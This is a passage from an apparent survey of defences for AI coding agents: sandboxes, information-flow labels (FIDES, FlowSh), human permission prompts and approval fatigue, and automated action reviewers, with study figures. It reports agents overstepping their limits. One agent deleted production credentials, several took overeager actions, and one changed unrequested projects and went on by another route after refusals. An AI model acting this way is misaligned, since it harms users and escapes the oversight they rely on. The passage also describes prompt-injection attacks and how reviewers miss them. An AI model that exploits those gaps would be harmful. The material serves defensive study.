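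Sandboxes also take work to set up. On recent versions of Ubuntu Linux, the default security policy blocks bubblewrap until an administrator adds an exception. Some common tools don't run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and the documentation suggests running Docker outside it. Users who try to keep Docker inside by connecting it to the main Docker service may undo the sandbox, because that service can control the whole computer. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for containers, which Anthropic recommends only if something else provides the isolation.

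A sandbox permits both good and bad actions inside its boundary. The agent that deleted the only copy of the production credentials while tidying a folder could have done so in any sandbox that let it change that folder. OpenAI advises developers to work on a separate branch and commit their changes often so they can recover earlier versions. This helps with files under version control, but developers often deliberately keep credentials out of version control.

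Kim, Trampert and colleagues measured how well fixed sandboxes protect and how much work they prevent. Their "standard" sandbox, modelled on Claude Code's local and cloud settings, protected important configuration files and allowed connections to common services such as GitHub. A "strict" version made the file system read-only and allowed connections only to package repositories, while a "lax" version allowed everything. The researchers ran GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each task in Terminal-Bench, the benchmark that Davidovich and colleagues used, and on 17 office tasks, such as managing email and sorting bug reports.

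They also created 19 prompt-injection attacks based on the office tasks. Once the planted text reached the model, they let the attacker control everything the model wrote, so that the attacks tested the sandbox alone, without any protection from the model's training.

With nobody to approve exceptions, the agent completed 77.9% of Terminal-Bench runs in the lax sandbox and 64.8% in the standard one. The strict sandbox stopped every attack but reduced the completion rate to 2.2%, because almost every programming task requires writing files. The loss of about 13 percentage points in the standard sandbox is within the range that Davidovich and colleagues found under their strictest policy.

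All 51 attacks that reached the model succeeded in the lax sandbox, compared with 3 of 39 in the standard one. Those three were runs of the same attack, which succeeded every time by changing a file that a code editor uses to run tasks automatically. The standard sandbox protected a list of sensitive files, but this one was evidently missing from it.

### Labelling data

A fixed list of destinations does not account for what the agent has read. A request to a public website is harmless if the agent has seen only public information, but it may be a leak if the agent has just opened a file of passwords. Information-flow control distinguishes these cases by attaching labels to data and checking them before each action.

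*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

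Ordinary code then checks each proposed action. The agent can take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision came from trusted sources. The policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also allows an action that sends data if every recipient has permission to read the data.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward a private message to an outside address. That email is untrusted, so once the agent has read it, both actions fail the trust condition. The agent can still send the summary because the manager has permission to read the project's emails. Forwarding the private message also fails the permission condition, so the code blocks it even if the model tries to follow the attacker's instruction.

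This protection could easily make an agent useless, because one untrusted email would be enough to mark the whole conversation as untrusted and rule out many later actions. In their survey, Kim and colleagues use the term "label creep" for how restrictions accumulate as an agent works.

FIDES reduces label creep by hiding some data from the main model. It stores an untrusted tool result in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The main model can tell a tool to use the variable without seeing what is in it. If it needs to know something about the content, it can ask a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A planted instruction might make that answer wrong, but it cannot make the quarantined model run a command.

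The Dual LLM pattern uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted material. Willison proposed it in 2023, and CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also uses it.

The pattern works better when the agent can plan its steps without seeing the data. For example, it can plan to send the latest report to a manager without reading the report. But if the user asks it to complete today's tasks in a to-do list, it has to read the list before it can plan its steps. Programming is usually closer to the second case, because an agent cannot plan a repair until it has read the error message and the code.

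Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. When they turned the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding data was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, the extra machinery made it complete 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent. These models are now old, and hiding data might affect task completion differently with current ones.

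### Labels for shell commands

FIDES checks an action before the agent takes it, which works when the tool has a predictable effect, such as sending an email. But a shell command can do almost anything, so Kim, Trampert and colleagues built FlowSh, a shell that tracks what each command does as it runs.

FlowSh starts each command in a bubblewrap sandbox. A monitor in the kernel records every file that the command opens, and a proxy records every site it contacts. FlowSh combines their labels with those of the agent's conversation and any hidden data in the command:

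$$\ell_{\text{command}} = \ell_{\text{conversation}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{hidden data}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{files opened}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{sites contacted}}$$

The symbol ⊔ means taking the stricter label. Everything the command produces gets the combined label, which FlowSh stores with each file so that it still applies in later sessions.

FlowSh holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows them. If the policy forbids any of the changes, the user accepts or rejects all of them together, because applying only some could leave the project in an inconsistent state. A network request can't be taken back, so FlowSh checks it before sending it. If FlowSh blocks the request, the agent can ask the user for permission and try again.

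The table compares the results when no one is available to give permission. The "simple labels" version marks all output from the shell and file tools as untrusted and secret.

| Defence | Terminal-Bench runs completed | Office runs completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 77.9% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 64.8% | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 2.2% | 47.1% | 0% |
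| Simple labels | 21.3% | 35.3% | 0% |
| FlowSh | 61.8% | 58.8% | 0% |

FlowSh stopped every attack and completed far more work than the other defences that did so. The standard sandbox did slightly better than FlowSh on Terminal-Bench and much better on the office tasks, but it failed to stop one kind of attack. For unattended work, the choice between them depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

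FlowSh's failures were concentrated in office tasks that combined untrusted material with secrets. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs of these tasks, compared with all 24 runs of the other office tasks. When someone was available to approve blocked actions, it completed 21 of the 27. This pattern results from FlowSh's policy, which restricts where an agent can send data only after the agent has read both secrets and untrusted material, which may contain malicious instructions.

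When a perfect approver was available, FlowSh asked for permission 0.4 times per completed Terminal-Bench task, compared with 9.7 times for the lax sandbox. This comparison overstates FlowSh's advantage because the researchers made each sandbox ask about every action it could not guarantee was safe, whereas the sandboxes in real products let most actions inside the boundary proceed without asking. Even without the comparison, the 0.4 figure shows that this kind of checking need not interrupt people constantly. Only 29 of the 181 completed runs involved any request.

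The protection depends on accurate labels. In the Terminal-Bench tests, the researchers marked all the task files as trusted. If a developer marked a whole repository as trusted, the check would not stop the agent from following an instruction planted in one of its files. FlowSh gives a single label to everything from one site, so it cannot distinguish a colleague's page on GitHub from a stranger's. The tests also treated package repositories as trusted, which would let an agent install a malicious package by mistake.

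The tested policy would also allow some overeager actions. For example, an agent that has read only trusted files could still send a secret somewhere it shouldn't on its own initiative. Kim, Trampert and colleagues say a stricter policy could catch such leaks but would require more requests for permission.

FlowSh also slows the agent down. Each shell call took between 412 and 982 milliseconds in total, compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. FlowSh stops every process when a command ends, so it cannot run a server in the background. This caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench when an approver was available.

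### Adoption in coding tools

Coding products have been slow to adopt information-flow control. Kim and colleagues found none in the versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands from late 2025 that they surveyed. Only OpenHands had any separation of privileges between its parts. In July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues described the protections in a newer version of Codex, none of which tracks whether text came from the user or from a stranger's web page.

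Some products get part of the benefit by simpler means. Codex in the cloud removes configured secrets before the agent reads anything, so the agent never has those secrets while it reads untrusted text. Anthropic's automated reviewer evaluates actions without access to tool results, so instructions planted in those results don't reach it. Both methods apply to every task in the same way and don't require anyone to label data.

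The survey gives several reasons fuller designs are hard to use, including slower performance, label creep and the difficulty of dividing an agent into parts that can still work together. Most research on separating privileges has also used simplified environments. FlowSh is a prototype for one version of Linux, and someone still has to decide which sources to trust.

Someone also has to decide whether to allow the actions FlowSh blocks. Without an approver, its completion rate on the office tasks fell from 88.2% to 58.8%. The approver in the experiment never made a mistake, refusing every action that resulted from an attack and allowing all the others. FlowSh can show a real user which secret is at risk and where the data would go, but Kim, Trampert and colleagues have not tested whether this helps people make better decisions.

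## Human approval of an agent's actions

A real approver, unlike the perfect one in the FlowSh experiment, is usually a developer in the middle of other work who has to judge each request from whatever the harness displays.

### Prompts, rules, plans and full access

A permission prompt lets a person approve or refuse one action before it runs. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent in Claude Code's manual mode is about to run a project's tests. The prompt shows the command (`npm test`), a description ("Run the test suite") and a line stating that the command requires approval. The developer can refuse, approve once, approve and skip the prompt for similar commands in future, or approve and switch to auto mode. A developer who refuses can attach a comment, which the agent receives as the reason before it continues. Refusing without a comment normally stops the agent.

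The approval prompt does not list the files a command will change or the sites it will contact, which often depend on code the command has not yet loaded. Some actions produce no prompt. Claude Code, for example, runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, including those that list a folder or display a file.

An allow rule removes the approval prompt for one kind of action. If the developer chooses not to be asked again about similar commands, Claude Code stores a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same repository. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Developers can also write rules by hand, using an asterisk to stand for any text. A rule for `git log *` allows only commands that display the project's history, while `git *` allows every git command, including those that discard work. A rule for `python *` is broader still, because it lets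 the agent run anything it can write in Python.

Claude Code also has ask rules, which always ask the user for approval, and deny rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. These rules match the text of a command, and there is often more than one way to write the same command. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule is not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold.

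A developer can also approve a whole plan at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic, the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, then writes a proposal. It normally cannot edit the code until the developer approves the proposal. The developer can also revise the proposal first or send it back for more planning. The approval options include reviewing each edit and letting the agent start work in auto mode. Reading the plan helps the developer notice whether the agent has misunderstood the task, but it gives little protection against an instruction planted in a file the agent has not yet opened.

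In full-access mode (`bypassPermissions` in Claude Code), tool calls run immediately without the developer's approval, with a few exceptions. For example, Claude Code still asks before running a command that it recognises would delete the home folder or another critical location. In the terminal, it refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. The first time a developer uses this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. Claude Code stores the answer and skips the dialog from then on. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access.

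### What the usage data show

Frequent prompts can cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had reported 93% in March, so the share refused fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Anthropic does not explain the change. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing.

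A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one command in 100 should be refused, a developer who judged every command correctly would still approve 99%. Anthropic accepts that most approval prompts are probably for routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

Its supporting evidence is that users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent proposes. However, people reject plans for different reasons. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan can easily be wrong without being dangerous, so the gap between 39% and 3% is weak evidence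 of how many dangerous commands users would catch.

The data on settings are harder to dismiss because they show people choosing in advance not to be asked for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a manually created rule. The share of active users who had given the agent permission to run practically anything was about 48% on the first reading and about 24% on the second.

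A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in full-access mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code at least once not to ask again about a shell command. Anthropic advises using full-access mode inside a container or virtual machine, but doesn't say how many of these sessions did so.

Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules so that the automated reviewer checks the commands they cover. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. If a developer returns to manual mode to check the agent's work personally but still has a rule allowing all Python commands, those commands will run without a prompt or an automated review.

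### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Anthropic also tested auto mode's automated reviewer on the same commands.

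The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also published the number of commands that only one of them stopped, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

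The testers missed 86.4% of the commands that should have been blocked, compared with 11.0% for the reviewer. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that the reviewer missed were also harder for people to catch.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random, and testers who had already seen 50 prompts might have been working faster.

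Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands. Fatigue was therefore not the whole problem, and shorter sessions would at best have raised the refusal rate to about 17%.

The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The low stakes are less of a problem for interpreting the change within sessions, because they were the same at the beginning and at the end.

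Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It designed the experiment and published it in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands closely resembled the categories the reviewer is instructed to block.

The experiment measured only missed dangerous commands. Each tester faced one dangerous command, and the results don't include how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer stopped, so a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect score.

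The comparison is also with typical human approval rather than careful approval. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment does not contradict that, but it suggests that few people review so carefully.

### What developers say they do

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was nearly as high among careful code reviewers, at 61%. Only 21% of respondents often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools.

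Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear more such stories and face more prompts, but a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers, for six of the seven types of action. These results suggest that an organisation shouldn't rely on warnings to make people read prompts, though they don't show that awareness makes people careless.

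Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people handle individual requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design a survey, which 115 others completed. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another, with three hours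 to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and shipped it after a test.

People look more carefully at requests that seem risky. In the survey, 76.6% did so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% for unexpected requests. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. But 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data, and read-only access is enough for an agent to obtain it. Someone who is less careful with read-only requests could therefore expose data they meant to withhold. In Claude Code, they might not be asked at all, because commands that only display a file run without a prompt.

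In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would probably have refused more often on a production system, though how much more often is unknown.

Like the survey by Wu and colleagues, this one relies on self-reports from a non-random sample. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, which may attract people with strong opinions about agents. Self-reports probably underestimate inattention, because people may not notice what they fail to read.

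### Rules that people set in advance

If people judge individual requests badly, they might do better by deciding in advance what to allow, when no task is waiting. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 non-developers, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry.

Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group of 34 approved or refused each action. A second group of 44 saw only the ten actions that a model had passed on, which included all seven unnecessary ones. The remaining 35 first chose a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending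 or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped the smallest share of excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action and 54% in the group that had a model's help. After adjustment, the rule writers were 20.1 percentage points behind the group that judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their gap with the model-assisted group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

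This happened because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted to decide on the actions those rules covered, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Before the simulation, participants had also given their preferences for particular actions. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" but then chosen an "ask" rule, and they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

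The middle option, "ask", is less cautious than it looks, because it protects only as well as the person who answers. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary one, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known that when they set the rules, and it's reasonable to want to see the case first when a broad category such as deletion covers both useful and harmful actions.

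Developers using Claude Code seem to err in the opposite direction from Yan's participants, who mostly declined to commit themselves. Many of these developers have rules that allow nearly everything. The difference may come from the number of prompts. Yan's participants faced at most 18 in about 11 minutes and had little reason to get rid of them, whereas a developer can face dozens or hundreds in a day.

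Yan's study also has weaknesses. The simulated actions had no real consequences, and Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. The main result was similar in the original random sample, where the rule-writing group and the first group differed by 25 points. The three groups also differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why the people who wrote rules approved more.

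### Fewer prompts, and better ones

Wu and colleagues recommend matching permissions to risk, so that low-risk actions run automatically, risky ones need approval and some never run. This should reduce the number of prompts and leave mostly those that deserve attention. Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts alone may not improve people's decisions much. The model-assisted group saw ten prompts instead of 18 and approved 46% of the excessive actions, while the group that saw all 18 approved 40%. Both groups saw few prompts, though, whereas the decline in Anthropic's experiment came over sessions of 50 or more.

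The content of an approval prompt may matter more. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use this example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* to argue that a prompt should explain what an action would accomplish given everything the agent has already done.

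In one study, 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The study compared four kinds of prompt, with 20 people per kind. The most detailed prompt quoted the user's original limits, specified the exact action and stated its consequence, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked that statement to the relevant steps in the agent's history.

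| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Claude Code's prompt displays the exact command, so it is closest to the prompt in the second row. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two rows was a 7.9-point reduction, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each of these two prompts led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.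 The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, so the results don't show whether the same prompts would work for shell commands, whose effects are harder to predict.

Even with the shortest prompt, people in this experiment did much better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The tasks were different, but unsafe requests were also much more common in this experiment, making up half the total. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless ones. People who rarely see an unsafe request have less reason to look for one. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, as they usually are in real work, so the 24.2% is probably optimistic for everyday use.

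Detailed prompts also take longer to answer. At the median times in the table, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the shortest prompt and about 28 with the most detailed one. A developer might accept the extra time for five requests a day but probably not for 100, so detailed prompts are practical only if the agent makes fewer requests.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether and how the user can undo the action. Their interviewees cared about this more than current prompts reflect, because deleting a file that version control can restore is very different from making a permanent change to the system. Irreversible actions could then get a stronger warning or a second confirmation. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, instead of a question that interrupts the work. Wu and colleagues go further and propose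 giving agents checkpoints, so that developers could undo mistakes without having to catch them all beforehand.

A permission is also a poor record of what the user intended. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent had stayed within its permissions, so checking those alone would not have caught the problem. Quoting the user's original request in the prompt, as Hossain and colleagues did, at least lets the approver compare the request with the agent's action. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent confirm the goal and scope before it starts.

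Refusals can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. Refusing a request to read a password file, for example, might mean that the agent should leave that file alone, or that it should not use the password at all. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users specify which they mean.

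They also object to treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people who click "allow" 20 times may only be tired or in a hurry. Yan is more willing to learn from such patterns and proposes that the system suggest a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. Asking for confirmation is safer than silently adjusting permissions, but a tired user can approve this prompt without reading it too.

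In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems. They found that commercial agents tend to offer only one alternative to constant approval requests, which is to let a model decide, and that users cannot always control how it decides. They found few research systems that demand little of the user and also enforce precise rules without a model's judgement.

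## Automated reviewers in place of the human approver

Anthropic introduced auto mode, an automated reviewer for Claude Code, in March 2026. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex. A reviewer has to judge what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Using a model avoids the fatigue people develop from reading requests, but the model can still get either judgement wrong.

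### What auto mode reviews

Claude Code sends only some actions to its reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it first applies the user's permission rules, so a narrow allow rule can let a command run without review. It then approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

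Skipping review of routine actions saves time, because each review delays the action and sends part of the conversation to another model. But Anthropic warns that even a narrow allow rule can let a destructive variant of a command run without review. Users who want more actions reviewed can turn on a setting that suspends all their allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is active.

Before a subagent starts, the classifier also reviews the task the main agent has given it. In the subagent's conversation, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's request, so a reviewer that checked only that conversation would treat the whole task as authorised by the user.

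### What the classifier reads

In the March design, the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removed the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example if the agent claimed that the user had already approved something. It removed the tool results to keep planted instructions away from the classifier. If such an instruction leads the agent to send the project's configuration data to an outside address, the classifier can still detect that the user did not request this.

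Because of this protection, the classifier lacks some relevant facts. Suppose the agent asks to cancel job "abc123", which the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up, and the classifier can't distinguish the two cases.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs before settling on this one. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced the classifier's decision. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

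Anthropic has since given the classifier some selected context. It now reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent also loads. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as a git reset, the harness checks the state of the repository and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives information on whether the destination of a code upload is public, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one.

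### How it decides

The classifier follows rules written in ordinary language, which Anthropic sorts into four levels. Hard denials, such as the built-in rule against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user says. Soft denials cover other destructive or risky actions. An administrator or user can write exceptions to the soft denials, and a direct request from the user can override them.

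A request authorises an action only if it describes that action specifically. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the remote repositories already connected to it, so organisations normally have to list their own servers and storage before the classifier allows routine work involving them.

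Users can also set limits during a conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that must hold.

Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

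When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user about further actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one.

This fallback requires a user to be present. In March, a run with no user to ask ended when it reached either limit. Under the current rules, the agent keeps working, although the blocked action still doesn't run. This prevents a series of false alarms from ending a long job, but it also lets an agent continue after repeatedly trying things it shouldn't.

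### The March error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported the error rate after each stage.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

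The second stage examines only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove blocks but never add them. It reduced needless blocks from about 850 per 10,000 calls to about 40. It also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, which raised the false-negative rate on the overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% rate represents about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (95% Wilson interval), and the increase between the stages comes from only five or six actions.

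The interval doesn't account for uncertainty from how Anthropic collected the cases. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same cases, so it would probably do worse than 6.6% on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning a force push, or might have approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

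Even a low false-positive rate regularly interrupts users. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is working. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block. The Gusto figure alone can't show how many of the denials stopped anything dangerous.

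### Later evidence from Anthropic

By August 2026, Anthropic had more evidence, including the experiment in which the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers. It had also run a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions.

Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and how to handle data. Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

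Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, their rate would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier blocked more harmless actions. It cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in real traffic.

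In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

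These percentages describe flagged sessions only, and the comparison depends on how often each mode gets flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 in auto mode. At these rates, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would be harmful, which reverses the result. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

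Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different work or habits. The gap held at every level of severity, so the choice of threshold is less likely to have produced it, but those differences between users could still explain it. The analysis is weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm, though it gives no sign that it causes more.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex runs ordinary commands in a sandbox, and actions that stay inside it run without review. When the agent needs to go outside, for example to reach the network or edit a file in another folder, it makes a request that would normally go to the user. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers the request instead. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* states that this changes who reviews a request but not the sandbox's limits.

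*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

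With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Auto-review reduced that to three, a factor of 240, which OpenAI rounds to about 200. Most of the saving comes from the reviewer approving 99% of the requests it saw. The sandbox had already kept more than nine in ten actions from needing review. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox settings.

To check that the reviewer wouldn't obstruct users, OpenAI looked at its decisions on requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. That shows close agreement with users, but people who approve nearly everything are a poor standard for safety. If a user and the reviewer both approved a dangerous request, that would count as a success in this test.

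OpenAI measured safety by recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denies. Recall was 90.3% on overeager actions and 99.3% on actions caused by prompt injection. Both sets of cases were synthetic, because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on.

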